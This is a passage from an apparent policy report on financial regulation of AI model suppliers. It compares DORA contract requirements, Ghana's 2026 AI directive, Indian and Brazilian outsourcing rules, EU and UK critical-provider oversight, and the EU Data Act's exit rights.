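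Subcontracting can also occur within one corporate group. A bank in Dublin contracts with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, which presumably relies on its American parent to develop and run the models. If so, the parent is arguably a subcontractor outside the EU. For critical functions, DORA requires the bank to weigh the risks of this arrangement before signing.

### What the suppliers offer

Microsoft has published one of the more detailed responses to DORA, a document that maps each requirement of Article 30 and of the subcontracting standard to a clause in its contracts, with commentary. The clauses are spread over seven sets of documents, including the product terms, the data protection terms, a financial services agreement and a DORA addendum.

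Microsoft wrote the addendum to add what its existing contracts lacked. It covers monitoring, reporting, data protection and material subcontractors, which Microsoft calls "Important Providers". A customer that disagrees with a material change involving an Important Provider gains an additional right to terminate. Microsoft offers the addendum to "eligible" financial entities.

A bank that buys Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service should ask whether Anthropic counts as an Important Provider. Anthropic runs the model there, so a Microsoft addendum that did not cover Anthropic would miss the most important part of the service. The addendum may be more useful for OpenAI's models, which Microsoft has long sold as part of its own cloud service.

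Google offers updated Google Cloud contract terms that address Article 30 and the subcontracting standard, but only on request, according to Google Cloud's *EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*. Google Cloud also publishes its own clause-by-clause mapping, in which it promises, for example, not to store data outside the regions that the customer selects. The updated terms would presumably cover Gemini when a bank buys it as a Google Cloud service. A bank should get this confirmed for the particular model, especially if another company developed it.

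OpenAI does not list a DORA addendum among its public contracts. Its *Terms & policies* includes Financial Services Terms, but these govern OpenAI's own financial products. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers customers a SOC 2 report covering July 2025 to June 2026 and certificates for international security and privacy standards. These documents could support an agreement on alternative assurance, but they do not give the bank or its supervisor a right of entry.

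OpenAI may well sign DORA terms privately. It has named Revolut as a customer, according to FF News' *Leading European Financial Services and Insurance Firms Deliver Impact with OpenAI*, and Revolut has a Lithuanian banking licence. Revolut may have negotiated an addendum, bought the models through a cloud company, or used them only in its British business, to which DORA does not apply.

Anthropic's standard terms include no DORA addendum. Anthropic can update the terms itself, but any other change requires a written amendment signed by both sides. An EU bank would therefore need such an amendment to add a DORA addendum, and the amendment should state that the addendum prevails over later versions of the standard terms.

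The conditions that smaller software companies set can work against small customers. Sentry, which sells error-monitoring software, lets any regulated customer sign a basic DORA addendum online, but offers the additional terms for critical functions only to customers on its Enterprise plan. A small bank may therefore have to buy a larger plan to get clauses the law requires.

DORA requires the full contract to be in one written document, on paper or in a durable, downloadable format. This is awkward for suppliers that spread their terms over several web pages. The translation company DeepL deals with this in its *DORA Addendum* by treating the addendum, the main agreement and the other amendments as one agreement. A bank that relies on such an arrangement should save a copy of every part.

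These addenda are of little help to the bank in Accra. The *DORA Addendum* from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, applies only to customers that DORA defines as financial entities. A Ghanaian bank could propose the same clauses but could not tell the supplier that EU law required them.

### Outsourcing rules and practice in the United Kingdom

British banks work under SS2/21, the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2021 supervisory statement on outsourcing. For material outsourcing, it covers many of the same topics as Article 30, including access and audit rights for the bank and the regulator. It also includes planning for a "stressed exit", meaning an exit after a supplier suddenly fails. Much of the statement sets out expectations rather than binding rules, so a bank has more room to justify a different approach than under Article 30.

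British lawyers writing in Solicitors Journal go further than either set of rules in describing what an AI contract should contain. They recommend a minimum notice period before a model changes, a separate environment where the bank can test the new version, and a right to delay its introduction if the risk is unacceptable. They also recommend that a bank leaving a supplier have access to the prompts, workflow settings and test data it would need to rebuild the service elsewhere, and that the supplier keep records of decisions for a period after the contract ends.

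Pinsent Masons' *Financial services firms need to secure oversight of suppliers' AI use* advises banks to ask for validation summaries and monitoring results rather than computer code. In it, Angus McFadyen argues that a bank does not need a technical "deep dive" into models that change constantly and should instead look for evidence of how the service behaves and how the supplier handles errors. This makes an audit more practical, but the bank then depends on tests that the supplier designed and ran.

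Both sources mainly concern suppliers that use AI to deliver another service, such as processing claims. A frontier provider that serves the same model to thousands of customers has less reason to let one bank postpone an update. It could keep the old version available for a while, but it would have to pay to run both versions.

### The July 2026 statement on frontier models

The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, published a joint statement on frontier AI on 31 July 2026, weeks after Anthropic had suspended two models worldwide. The statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*, deals almost entirely with cyberattacks. The authorities warn that frontier models can quickly find and exploit software flaws, attack infrastructure that many firms share and take advantage of single points of failure.

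The authorities encourage banks to respond through prevention, detection and management. Prevention includes keeping an up-to-date inventory of systems and their AI components, and installing security patches faster. For detection, banks should move from periodic checks towards continuous monitoring. Management covers backups, recovery plans and tests that simulate several systems failing at once. They also want directors to follow these risks continuously and set aside enough money for them.

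An annex gives examples of each measure, but the authorities say it "does not establish additional requirements". Banks can adapt the measures to their size, complexity and risk.

The European Supervisory Authorities tell banks to identify their dependencies on cloud companies and other outside services because attackers could map and exploit them. They do not discuss what a bank should do if a provider withdraws a model. A bank could use its list of these dependencies to find out which of its processes would stop if it lost access to a model, either on its own initiative or as part of the exit planning that DORA already requires.

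The statement places no duties on model providers, but Goodwin expects it to affect them through their customers. Banks are likely to ask providers more detailed questions about how they develop and deploy models, how the models fail, and which subcontractors and cloud companies they depend on. Goodwin compares this to the scrutiny cloud companies already face. The authorities have also begun asking the critical providers they supervise directly about the same risks, and plan to take those risks into account in their 2027 examinations.

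### What happens when a supplier refuses

Suppose the Dublin bank asks for the critical-function terms and the provider declines. The bank's supervisor is the Central Bank of Ireland, or the European Central Bank (ECB) if the bank is significant enough. Under DORA, the supervisor can inspect the bank, order it to correct the breach, impose a financial penalty and name it publicly. It can also require the bank to stop the practice temporarily or permanently. National law may also let it penalise the managers responsible.

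The supervisor cannot use any of these powers to order an ordinary supplier to sign the terms or admit an inspector. Its strongest measure is to make the bank stop using the model, in which case the provider loses one customer and the bank loses the service. The threat is more effective if many banks would have to leave at once. A bank that had pressed for the terms and recorded the provider's refusal might receive a smaller penalty, since the supervisor must consider the bank's degree of responsibility.

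The authorities can also recommend changes directly to a supplier they have designated as critical. If the supplier does not address the risks and a bank does not manage them adequately, the national supervisor can, as a last resort, order the bank to suspend or end its use of the service. The supervisor must first warn the bank and must give it enough time to carry out its exit plan.

Proportionality, the principle that a firm's duties should match its size and risk, can justify fewer audits or a simpler exit plan. Goodwin advises suppliers to make sure that banks observe it when negotiating, but suppliers may overstate what it excuses. Article 30 contains no general exemption for small banks, and its only relaxation based on size is for microenterprises, firms with fewer than ten staff and low turnover or assets. These firms may agree to leave inspections to an independent third party that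 the supplier appoints, provided they can request information from that party at any time.

There is little public evidence of how many contracts still fail to meet the requirements. In August 2025, seven months after DORA began to apply, Osborne Clarke reported that many financial institutions were still having trouble with categorisation. A bank that wrongly decides a service is outside the rules, or supports no critical function, may sign a contract without the required terms. Lalone and Watson (2026) list "contract remediation" as a subject of their article on DORA in the *Journal of Financial Compliance*, which suggests that correcting old contracts was still a concern.

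The ECB has also told the chief executives of the largest banks to resolve open supervisory findings on ICT without delay. Those findings cover ICT and security weaknesses in general, so readers cannot tell from them how many contracts lack an audit or exit clause. The banks' contract registers would be a better source, but supervisors must keep the business information they receive under DORA confidential.

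## What bank regulators in smaller and lower-income countries require

On paper, banks in Ghana have a more specific right to inspect AI models than banks in the EU. The EU's DORA requires a general right of inspection for critical functions. The Bank of Ghana's *Cyber and Information Security Directive* also names the parts of a model that an auditor must be able to examine, including its design and the origin of its training data. The directive dates from March 2026, replaces rules from 2018 and applies alongside the Outsourcing Directive.

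The new directive also closes the gap that the Outsourcing Directive left for models inside subscription software. It covers any AI system that materially affects decisions such as credit scoring, whether the bank built it, bought it or received it as part of another product.

### What a Ghanaian AI contract must contain

Under the Bank of Ghana's 2026 directive, every contract for an AI system must provide for at least the following:

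- disclosure of the model's purpose, data sources, training methods and performance
- full audit rights for the bank and the central bank over the model's design, training data, logic and performance logs
- measurable targets for accuracy, fairness and reliability, with a fallback if the model fails
- liability for errors, bias and misuse
- notice before significant changes to the algorithm or its data
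- a way for people affected by a decision to dispute it before a human

A mandatory annex also requires that the bank be able to "independently validate, retrain, or replace" the supplier's model. A bank can realistically validate a model by testing it on old loan applications, and it can replace the model by moving to another one. It can't realistically retrain the model, because the provider keeps the weights. At most, the provider might let the bank adapt the model using the bank's own examples.

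Anthropic's standard terms fall well short of this list. The audit right in its data addendum covers the protection of customer data, and its main terms contain no duty to announce a changed model. It is less clear whether the liability clause falls short. Anthropic could say that its cap of twelve months' fees is a defined liability provision, which is roughly what the directive requires, and the directive requires compensation mechanisms only "where applicable".

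The hardest term to obtain is the audit of training data, because frontier providers treat the details of that data as a trade secret. A provider might show an auditor a summary or a description of how it filters data, but disclosing a full record of its sources would give competitors useful information and might lead to copyright claims. A bank that insisted on the literal wording would probably have to do without the model.

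The directive is less strict about ordinary security audits. Its sample clause lets the bank inspect the supplier on 30 days' notice, or immediately after a security incident, and makes the supplier pay reasonable costs if the audit finds material non-compliance. The clause also lets the bank rely on a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 report instead of visiting the supplier. Anthropic and OpenAI already supply SOC 2 reports, so a bank could use those to meet this requirement.

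However, those reports cover security controls and would not show whether a model rates traders with irregular incomes fairly. A bank could therefore satisfy the general audit clause with a report providers already offer and still breach the AI clause.

### One hour to report an incident

The 2026 directive requires a supplier to notify the bank within one hour of confirming or reasonably suspecting a security incident that could affect the bank's data, services or operations. The Outsourcing Directive doesn't set a deadline in hours.

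A contract that complied with the Ghanaian rule would require Anthropic to give notice within one hour of discovering a leak. Anthropic's standard data addendum would allow it 48 hours, and would require notice only if the leak affected personal data. The Ghanaian clause is not limited to personal data, so it would still protect a bank that had removed names and account numbers before sending its data.

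One hour is very short for a company with customers in many countries. The provider's staff may not know within an hour of an incident whose data is affected, and a provider that accepted the clause might send every Ghanaian bank a vague warning whenever it suspected a problem. The directive's checklist for cloud suppliers gives 24 hours as an example notification period. A provider would presumably propose that longer period, but the one-hour limit is in the binding part of the text.

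The directive sets no minimum notice period for a change to the model, so a provider could arguably comply by announcing a new version the evening before introducing it. The bank would need to negotiate a notice period long enough to rerun its old loan applications through the new version, and to define which changes count as significant.

The bank itself must notify the central bank immediately of an AI incident that could cause material losses, systemic bias or widespread harm to customers. An update that lowered the ratings of thousands of small traders would probably qualify, but if the provider did not consider the update significant, the bank would have to discover the problem on its own.

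The bank must also keep logs for seven years that record which version of the model handled each significant decision. But it can record only the version name that the provider gives it. If the provider changes the model behind that name, as DeepSeek has done, an investigator will be unable to tell which model drafted an assessment, even from a complete log.

### Approval before the bank starts

A Ghanaian bank needs the central bank's written approval before it outsources a core function, moves to cloud services or introduces AI. One application might cover all three, but the requirements come from different provisions.

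The bank's board must first discuss the risks and give preliminary approval. The model then has to pass independent validation, including tests with unusual or hostile inputs, and senior management and the board must approve the results. If the Bank of Ghana would classify the service as outsourcing a core function, the bank also submits the draft contract, its risk assessments and a signed statement from the supplier acknowledging the rules on customer information and data security.

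The application is incomplete without the provider's signed statement about Ghanaian banking rules, which gives the provider an early chance to refuse. A small customer can accept Anthropic's standard terms online without speaking to anyone, but it cannot get a signed statement that way.

The Outsourcing Directive also requires fresh approval when a bank amends a contract for a core function. Anthropic's revisions to its terms normally take effect after 30 days. The central bank promises only to acknowledge an application within ten working days and sets no deadline for a decision. Read literally, the rules could leave a bank using a model under terms that the central bank has not approved. A bank can avoid this by negotiating a clause that keeps the approved terms in force until the bank accepts new ones.

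The central bank can also require changes to any AI contract that it considers inconsistent with cybersecurity, data protection or financial stability. It can give this order only to the bank that signed the contract. The provider can refuse the changes, and the bank would then have to stop using the model or disobey the central bank.

### Leaving the provider and keeping data in Ghana

Ghana's exit rules are similar to DORA's. A contract for a core function must provide a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running and helps move it elsewhere, but neither directive sets a minimum length for this period. The 2026 directive's sample clause gives the supplier seven days after termination to hand over all data. The bank must also have a documented exit strategy and be able to switch from a critical AI system to a second model or a manual process.

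The Bank of Ghana requires banks to consider political risk in the supplier's country when they write continuity plans for core functions. A bank using an American model should therefore plan for a US export order that cuts off its access, even if it thinks one unlikely. The rule is useful because a bank can follow it without the provider's agreement, for example by training loan officers to write assessments by hand or by keeping a second model ready.

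The 2026 directive also sets recovery targets for suppliers. Those critical to daily operations must plan to restore service in under four hours, and those of medium importance in under 24. The 19-day outage in the earlier example was 114 times as long as the four-hour limit. Such a target would help the bank prove a breach if the provider's own systems had failed, but it would not allow the provider to ignore a government order.

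How much data the bank may send abroad is less clear. News Ghana's *BoG's New Cyber Rules Force Banks to Bring Data Home* reported that banks must store all sensitive financial information in Ghana and may host only non-sensitive, customer-facing services in the cloud. GhanaWeb (2026) also reported limits on hosting sensitive financial data abroad. But an annex to the directive allows transfers of personal data outside Ghana with proper safeguards and the central bank's approval.

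The two accounts are compatible if the central bank withholds approval for sensitive data. The older ban on storing customer information in public clouds adds to the uncertainty. The Outsourcing Directive takes that ban from paragraph 56(7) of the 2018 cybersecurity rules, but paragraph 56 of the rules that replaced them covers managing employees. A bank should ask the central bank in writing which restriction applies before it sends any loan file to a foreign model.

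The directive requires banks to hold their own encryption keys for data stored in the cloud. This protects the data in storage, but not when a bank uses a hosted language model to summarise an applicant's accounts, because the provider's machines must process the text in readable form.

### India and Brazil compared with Ghana

Ghana appears to have borrowed from India. The Reserve Bank of India (2023) attached an appendix called "Usage of Cloud Computing Services" to its directions on IT outsourcing, and Ghana's 2024 directive has an annex with the same title. Both countries also exempt text-message gateways and off-the-shelf software. This could help the bank in Accra, because a provider that has already negotiated with Indian banks will recognise some of the clauses.

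The Indian directions require banks to hold audit rights over overseas IT suppliers, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. Banks must also monitor political, social, economic and legal conditions in the supplier's country. The directions apply to material outsourcing. Mondaq's *RBI Master Direction on IT Outsourcing by Regulated Entities* describes this as services that could significantly affect the bank's business if disrupted, or materially affect its customers if data were lost. That definition probably covers a model that drafts credit assessments for thousands of borrowers, but it might not cover a general chatbot for office staff.

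The Central Bank of Brazil's *Resolution CMN 4,893 of February 26, 2021* relies more on independent audit reports and on cooperation between supervisors. Before a bank buys an important cloud service from abroad, it must identify the countries where the supplier may provide the service and process data. The Central Bank of Brazil should have an information-sharing agreement with the supervisors in those countries. If there is no agreement, the bank buying the service must request authorisation at least 60 days before signing.

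This addresses a weakness in Ghana's rules. The Bank of Ghana may contact a foreign supervisor about a supplier, but it does not require an agreement beforehand. Even with an agreement, American bank supervisors may have little information to share about Anthropic or OpenAI, because they do not ordinarily supervise either company.

The table compares the three countries' main rules with Anthropic's standard terms. The Indian column is based on the 2023 directions and the Brazilian column on the 2021 resolution.

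| Requirement | Ghana | India | Brazil | Anthropic's standard terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Audit by the bank** | Yes, including model design and training data | Yes, including suppliers abroad | Access to independent audit reports | Data controls only, normally once a year |
| **Access for the regulator** | Direct access and on-site inspection | Yes, including suppliers abroad | Access to contracts, records and stored data | No separate right |
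| **Incident reports** | Supplier tells the bank within one hour | Early enough for the bank to tell the regulator within six hours of detection | Prompt, with no fixed number of hours | 48 hours, for personal data breaches |
| **Prior approval** | For core functions, cloud services and AI | Not generally | Only where supervisors have no agreement | Not applicable |
| **Exit** | Exit strategy, transition period and help with the move | Exit strategy and cooperation with the new supplier | Transfer of data and a continuity plan | Copy of data, with no transition period |
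| **Data at home** | Transfers of personal data need approval, and press reports describe a stricter rule | Payment data must be stored in India | No general rule | No promise to store data in the customer's country |
| **Foreign supervisor's cooperation** | Not required in advance | Not required in advance | Agreement required, or special authorisation | Not applicable |

The strictness of a country's rules evidently doesn't reflect its bargaining power. Of the three countries, Ghana has the smallest market but the most demanding requirements. India and Brazil offer providers far more customers, but their outsourcing rules don't require an audit of training data.

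Suppliers adapt to large markets. Google Cloud, for example, has published a document that lists, for each paragraph of the Brazilian resolution, the matching clauses in its financial services contract. A Brazilian bank can start negotiations with that document instead of explaining its own law to the supplier.

Brazil has also tightened its security rules for banks, but the changes ask little more of foreign suppliers. The Central Bank of Brazil's *Resolution CMN No. 5,274, of December 18, 2025* (2025) requires banks to adopt specific security controls and to isolate the systems that connect them to the national payment networks. Baker McKenzie's *Brazil BCB and CMN establish additional cyber security requirements* (2025) adds that an independent company must test each institution's defences every year. Banks can do most of this themselves, so compliance depends less on a provider's willingness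 to cooperate.

### Kenya, Namibia and the United Arab Emirates

Kenyan banks have asked their central bank for guidance on AI. In a survey the Central Bank of Kenya (2025) published in July 2025, 93 per cent of institutions surveyed wanted formal guidance, according to Business Today's *CBK sets new tone for responsible AI*. They wanted clarity on governance, risk management and incident reporting. The central bank responded by preparing a guidance note, which Business Today described as the first of its kind for the country's financial sector.

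The general rules for Kenyan banks are much older. The Central Bank of Kenya lists prudential guidelines from 2013, and its cybersecurity guidance dates from 2017. Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner issued its own *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026. That office is responsible for personal data, but banks also need their financial supervisor to say what an exit plan or inspection clause should contain.

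Namibia has about three million people and a much smaller market than Ghana, but the Bank of Namibia's *Outsourcing and Cloud Computing* (2022) covers the same main subjects as larger countries' rules, including due diligence, the outsourcing contract, continuity planning and the supervisor's access to information. For a small central bank, getting a foreign provider to accept such rules is much harder than writing them.

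The United Arab Emirates is small but rich, so it helps separate the effect of size from that of income. The outsourcing standards of its central bank, the CBUAE, require a bank's board to be informed of and approve the outsourcing of a material activity. They also direct banks to consider overreliance on third parties and the risk that several suppliers depend on the same subcontractor. In February 2026, the CBUAE (2026) added guidance on the responsible use of AI that emphasizes consumer protection.

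Strict rules are easier for banks in wealthier countries to meet. AWS and Microsoft have both opened data centres in the Emirates, so a bank there is more likely to find a cloud service that keeps data in the country. News Ghana notes that the nearest AWS, Microsoft and Google data centres to Accra are all outside Ghana. The same local storage rule could therefore raise an Emirati bank's costs somewhat but leave a Ghanaian bank without the service.

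### Little public evidence of enforcement

The published rules and press coverage of them mention no case in which one of these central banks refused to approve a frontier model, fined a bank over an AI contract or inspected a foreign model provider. They also mention no provider that refused to sign the required terms. This is weak evidence that no such cases exist, because supervisors usually keep approval decisions confidential and Ghana's AI clauses were only nine months old in December 2026.

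The rules allow exemptions. According to Mondaq, foreign banks with branches in India may depart from specific parts of the directions if they convince the regulator that they have good reason. Ghana's 2026 directive sorts institutions into five tiers and lets those in the lower tiers use alternative controls for some requirements or apply for an exemption. News Ghana reported that rural banks and microfinance companies would face lighter duties than commercial banks. A mid-sized commercial bank like the one in the example is unlikely to get much relief.

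The fine for breaching Ghana's Outsourcing Directive is 12,000 cedis, on the order of $1,000, according to My Republic Online's *BoG issues new outsourcing rules to strengthen financial sector governance*. A fine that size would do little to deter a bank that spends $200,000 a year on a model. The central bank can also impose other sanctions, and its power to withhold approval is probably a greater deterrent.

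### The dilemma of strict rules in a small market

Ghana's central bankers defend the strict approach as being in the national interest. Governor Johnson Asiama said at the launch of the 2026 directive that the central bank now safeguards "the data that powers our economy", News Ghana reported. First Deputy Governor Zakari Mumuni called cybersecurity a matter of national and economic security.

Strict rules also help a bank negotiate. If a rule requires advance notice of model changes, the bank can show the provider that it may not lawfully sign a contract without that term, and that every other bank in the country will request it too. Without such a rule, the provider can treat the request as one customer's preference and decline it. The Kenyan survey suggests that many banks would welcome this kind of support, although they asked for clarity, not necessarily strictness.

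The argument works only if the provider wants the market enough to meet its conditions. Suppose a provider would spend $50,000 on lawyers and staff to prepare a Ghanaian addendum. The provider might well decide the contract is not worth the trouble for a single bank that pays $200,000 a year. If 20 banks used the same addendum, the cost would fall to $2,500 per bank. Each inspection would still cost extra, and a provider would not be comfortable opening its training data however many customers it had.

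A provider that finds the terms too expensive can decline to sign, leaving the bank without the model. The bank might then turn to a less capable model that it can run on its own machines. It would have more control over versions and data, but it would need the hardware and staff.

The other likely result is that banks comply only on paper. Ghana's directive lets a bank vary its checks with a supplier's importance. Critical suppliers need a full independent audit, while those with little impact and no access to confidential data can certify themselves. A bank that removes names from its loan files might conclude that its model provider belongs in the lowest category, even though its loan officers depend on the model every day.

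Second Deputy Governor Asante-Asiedu warned that such rules work only if even the smallest institutions can carry them out, according to Ghana News Agency's *BoG to strengthen cybersecurity support for smaller financial institutions* (2026). She was speaking about cybersecurity in general, but her warning applies especially to AI, because a small bank may obtain the right to review a model's design and have nobody on staff who could do it.

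The argument for lighter rules is that providers can readily comply with them. The clearest example is Brazil's reliance on independent audit reports, since a provider can commission one report and send it to every customer, and the bank does not need its own specialists in San Francisco. But the bank gets only the information the auditor was hired to collect, which may not include how the model treats the bank's borrowers. If a rule does not cover model changes, the bank also cannot cite it when asking for notice of them.

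Ghana would probably get more from its rules by ranking them. A provider can give advance notice of a new model version cheaply, by sending the same email to all its customers. Keeping the old version available for a period costs more but is still feasible. Inspecting training data is expensive and commercially sensitive, and a bank could learn more about its own risks by testing the model on past loan applications.

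The central bank could use its existing authority over AI contracts to publish one addendum with a few firm demands, accept assurance reports for security, and state which failures would lead it to refuse approval. Providers would have a single document to consider for the whole country, and a bank whose provider rejected it would know before building its lending process around the model.

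## Laws that bind the provider directly

Even with one addendum for the whole country, the Bank of Ghana could give orders only to Ghanaian banks. The EU and the United Kingdom, by contrast, have given their financial supervisors power over the largest technology suppliers. Regardless of what the customer negotiated, other recent laws require cloud companies to let customers leave, and AI developers to document their models and report serious incidents.

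### Why supervisors looked beyond the contract

A supervisor that checks contracts examines one bank at a time. Suppose 200 European banks use the same model, and each has a tested plan to move to the same alternative. Every plan might pass inspection, but if the model failed, all 200 would ask one company for extra capacity in the same week.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has monitored this kind of dependence since 2017. According to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024), the committee concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few cloud companies and other critical suppliers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw those suppliers directly. The preamble to DORA (EUR-Lex text) gives another, practical reason for direct oversight. If every national supervisor inspected the same supplier separately, none would get a complete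 picture, and the supplier would face many overlapping requests.

Suppliers cause a third of ICT failures, according to the first annual report under DORA, cited by Walker (2026) in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. In November 2026, ECB research found that banks and asset managers could share a risk by using the same AI technology, even for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

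### How the EU chooses critical providers

DORA lets the three European Supervisory Authorities designate a technology supplier as a critical provider. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the first designations. The authorities collected the registers in which financial firms list their ICT contracts, then assessed each candidate's systemic importance, its role in critical or important functions, and how easily customers could replace it. They notified the suppliers they considered critical, gave them a chance to object, and published the final list on 18 November 2025.

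ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies. The grouping below is by their main business, because the list itself gives only names.

| Main business | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud services and software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| Consulting and IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
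| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services, LSEG Data and Risk |

No specialist AI developer is on the list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop models, but the designated companies are the European subsidiaries that sell their cloud services.

DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), published on 3 December, reported no additions and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were not included. It also reported that officials at a conference in Paris the day before had said AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but had given no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) gave a similar account of the conference.

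Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. Under Article 31 of DORA, as reproduced by Springlex (2022), a supplier can apply to be designated, and the authorities must decide within six months. A designated supplier pays fees that cover the cost of its oversight, but it may prefer dealing with one European examination team rather than answering separate questions from dozens of national supervisors. Designation might also reassure banks that hesitate to buy.

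Replaceability is probably the hardest criterion to apply to a frontier model. The authorities consider how many competing suppliers there are and what it costs to move data and workloads. Several companies sell comparable models, which counts against designation. The time needed to switch counts in favour, since a bank that has built its lending process around one model's behaviour may still need months to move. The registers may also understate dependence on a model if banks buy it inside another vendor's software.

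### What the overseer can inspect

One of the three European authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each critical provider. It can demand records, take copies, summon the company's representatives to explain them, and enter and seal business premises. An inspection covers all the systems and data that contribute to the company's services for financial firms. The overseer normally gives reasonable notice, but can arrive unannounced in an emergency or if notice would make the inspection ineffective.

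The Lead Overseer sets the scope of an inspection itself, unlike a customer under Anthropic's standard terms. It brings a joint team with staff from the European authorities and national supervisors, so a small bank doesn't need its own specialists.

If a supplier blocks an inspection or withholds information, the overseer can impose a daily penalty. Article 35, also reproduced by Springlex (2022), sets the maximum at 1 per cent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for no more than six months. For a company with an annual turnover of $36.5 billion, the calculation is:

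$36.5 billion ÷ 365 × 1% = $1 million a day

$1 million × 182 days = $182 million

The maximum penalty for one such refusal is therefore about half a per cent of the company's annual turnover. A large provider could afford that to protect an important secret, but it would also risk losing its European financial customers.

A critical provider from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months of designation, or EU financial firms may no longer use it. The overseer can then collect penalties from a company within its jurisdiction. The provider may still store data and run its machines outside the EU. Anthropic already has an Irish subsidiary that contracts with European customers, so it would probably have little difficulty meeting this requirement.

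Inspecting premises outside the EU is harder. According to Springlex's *Exercise of the powers of the Lead Overseer outside the Union* (2022), the overseer may inspect them only if it cannot achieve its aims through the subsidiary or on premises in the EU. DORA's preamble adds that the supplier must consent and that the foreign authorities must have been informed and not have objected. Even after designation, the overseer could therefore inspect Anthropic's San Francisco offices only if Anthropic consented and American authorities did not object. WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* found risk managers unsure how far EU regulators could impose their will on foreign technology companies.

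The existing designations reach some frontier models indirectly. AWS runs Claude on its own machines for Bedrock customers, so an inspection of AWS could presumably examine how it secures and updates them, though it would not cover Anthropic's training records or its tests of new versions. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third Party Providers* (2025) suggests that the authorities could monitor companies further down the supply chain by assessing how designated suppliers manage subcontractors. That might not work for Claude on Bedrock, because Anthropic is the seller and not obviously AWS's subcontractor.

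### What happens after an inspection

The overseer has three months from the end of an inspection to issue recommendations. The supplier then has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why it won't. If it gives no answer, or an inadequate one, the overseer normally publishes the supplier's name and the nature of the problem.

The daily penalty covers only information and access, so it cannot be used to make a supplier follow a recommendation. That pressure has to come through the supplier's customers, whose national supervisors can order them to suspend their use of the service as a last resort.

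The recommendations concern ICT risk, such as security and continuity. The assessment also covers whether customers can move their data and applications elsewhere, which is directly relevant to the exit right. A Lead Overseer could reasonably object if a provider changed a model without testing it or telling customers. It would have less reason to investigate whether the model rated market traders fairly, unless poor change management had caused the unfairness.

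### The British regime

The United Kingdom made its first designations on 10 July 2026, and oversight began three days later. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. All four are also on the EU's list.

The Treasury designates the suppliers, usually on the regulators' recommendation. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversee them jointly. These regulators can make and enforce rules that bind designated suppliers, a more direct power than the EU overseer's power to make recommendations.

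Designated companies must also communicate promptly with regulators and with the firms that rely on them, particularly during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). This gives those firms something close to a notification right without having to negotiate it, but it covers only services to the British financial sector.

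Earlier in 2026, a committee of MPs had urged the Treasury to designate both AI and cloud providers, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The Treasury designated only companies known mainly for cloud services and business software. It can add others at any time, and the law sets no limit on the number.

Neither regime replaces the contract. Banks in both jurisdictions remain responsible for their own due diligence and contingency plans, so the bank in Dublin would still need its Article 30 terms even if the EU designated Anthropic.

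### Leaving under the EU Data Act

The EU Data Act gives customers a statutory exit right. It has applied since September 2025 and covers what it calls data processing services, which include most cloud computing. The supplier's contract must allow the customer to leave in stages:

1. The customer gives notice, which the contract may not set at more than two months.
2. A transition period of up to 30 days follows, in which the supplier keeps the service running and gives reasonable help with the move.
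3. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the supplier must say so within 14 working days of the request and justify a longer period of up to seven months. The customer may also extend the transition once.
4. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data before the supplier erases it.

If the bank in Dublin gave notice on 1 March 2027, the notice period would end by 1 May and the ordinary transition by 31 May. The bank could retrieve its data until at least 30 June. If the supplier justified the full seven months, the transition could last until 1 December.

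The process begins when the customer decides to leave. If the provider ends the contract or suspends the service, the bank cannot rely on these steps to keep the service running.

The Act probably covers a model that a provider sells through an interface, although its definition does not mention AI. The definition requires on-demand network access to a shared pool of scalable computing resources. Customers of a hosted model use shared machines without managing them, as do customers of online software, and the Act clearly covers many online software services. A provider could still argue that its customers buy text rather than computing.

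If so, the customer can export its inputs and outputs, and data that its use of the service helped generate, but not the provider's trade secrets. The bank would get its prompts and old credit assessments. It could not take the model's weights, and would have trouble claiming a version adapted to its own examples, because that version would also contain the provider's weights. The Act requires suppliers of basic computing infrastructure to help customers get equivalent functions after they switch. For other services, it requires open interfaces and data in a common format, so the bank would still have to rebuild and retest its lending tool.

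From 12 January 2027 suppliers may no longer charge customers for switching, including for transferring data out. Until then they may charge no more than the switch costs them. The ban does not cover early termination penalties, so the bank might still owe OpenAI the rest of a minimum commitment. Suppliers may also still pass on the cost of transferring data when a customer uses two services in parallel, as a bank with a standby model might.

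Free data transfer saves little money for a bank that uses a language model. A million loan assessments of 10 kilobytes each total 10 gigabytes, which would cost 90 cents to move at a typical cloud price of nine US cents per gigabyte. The main costs of leaving are staff time and retesting, which the Act leaves mostly to the customer.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the switching rules for custom-made services under older contracts, and for similar contracts with smaller suppliers. The proposal is part of its Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several digital laws. A standard interface to an AI model would probably not qualify as custom-made. A bank with a custom-made system would need to check whether the proposal has become law before relying on the original rules.

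### The British inquiry into cloud services

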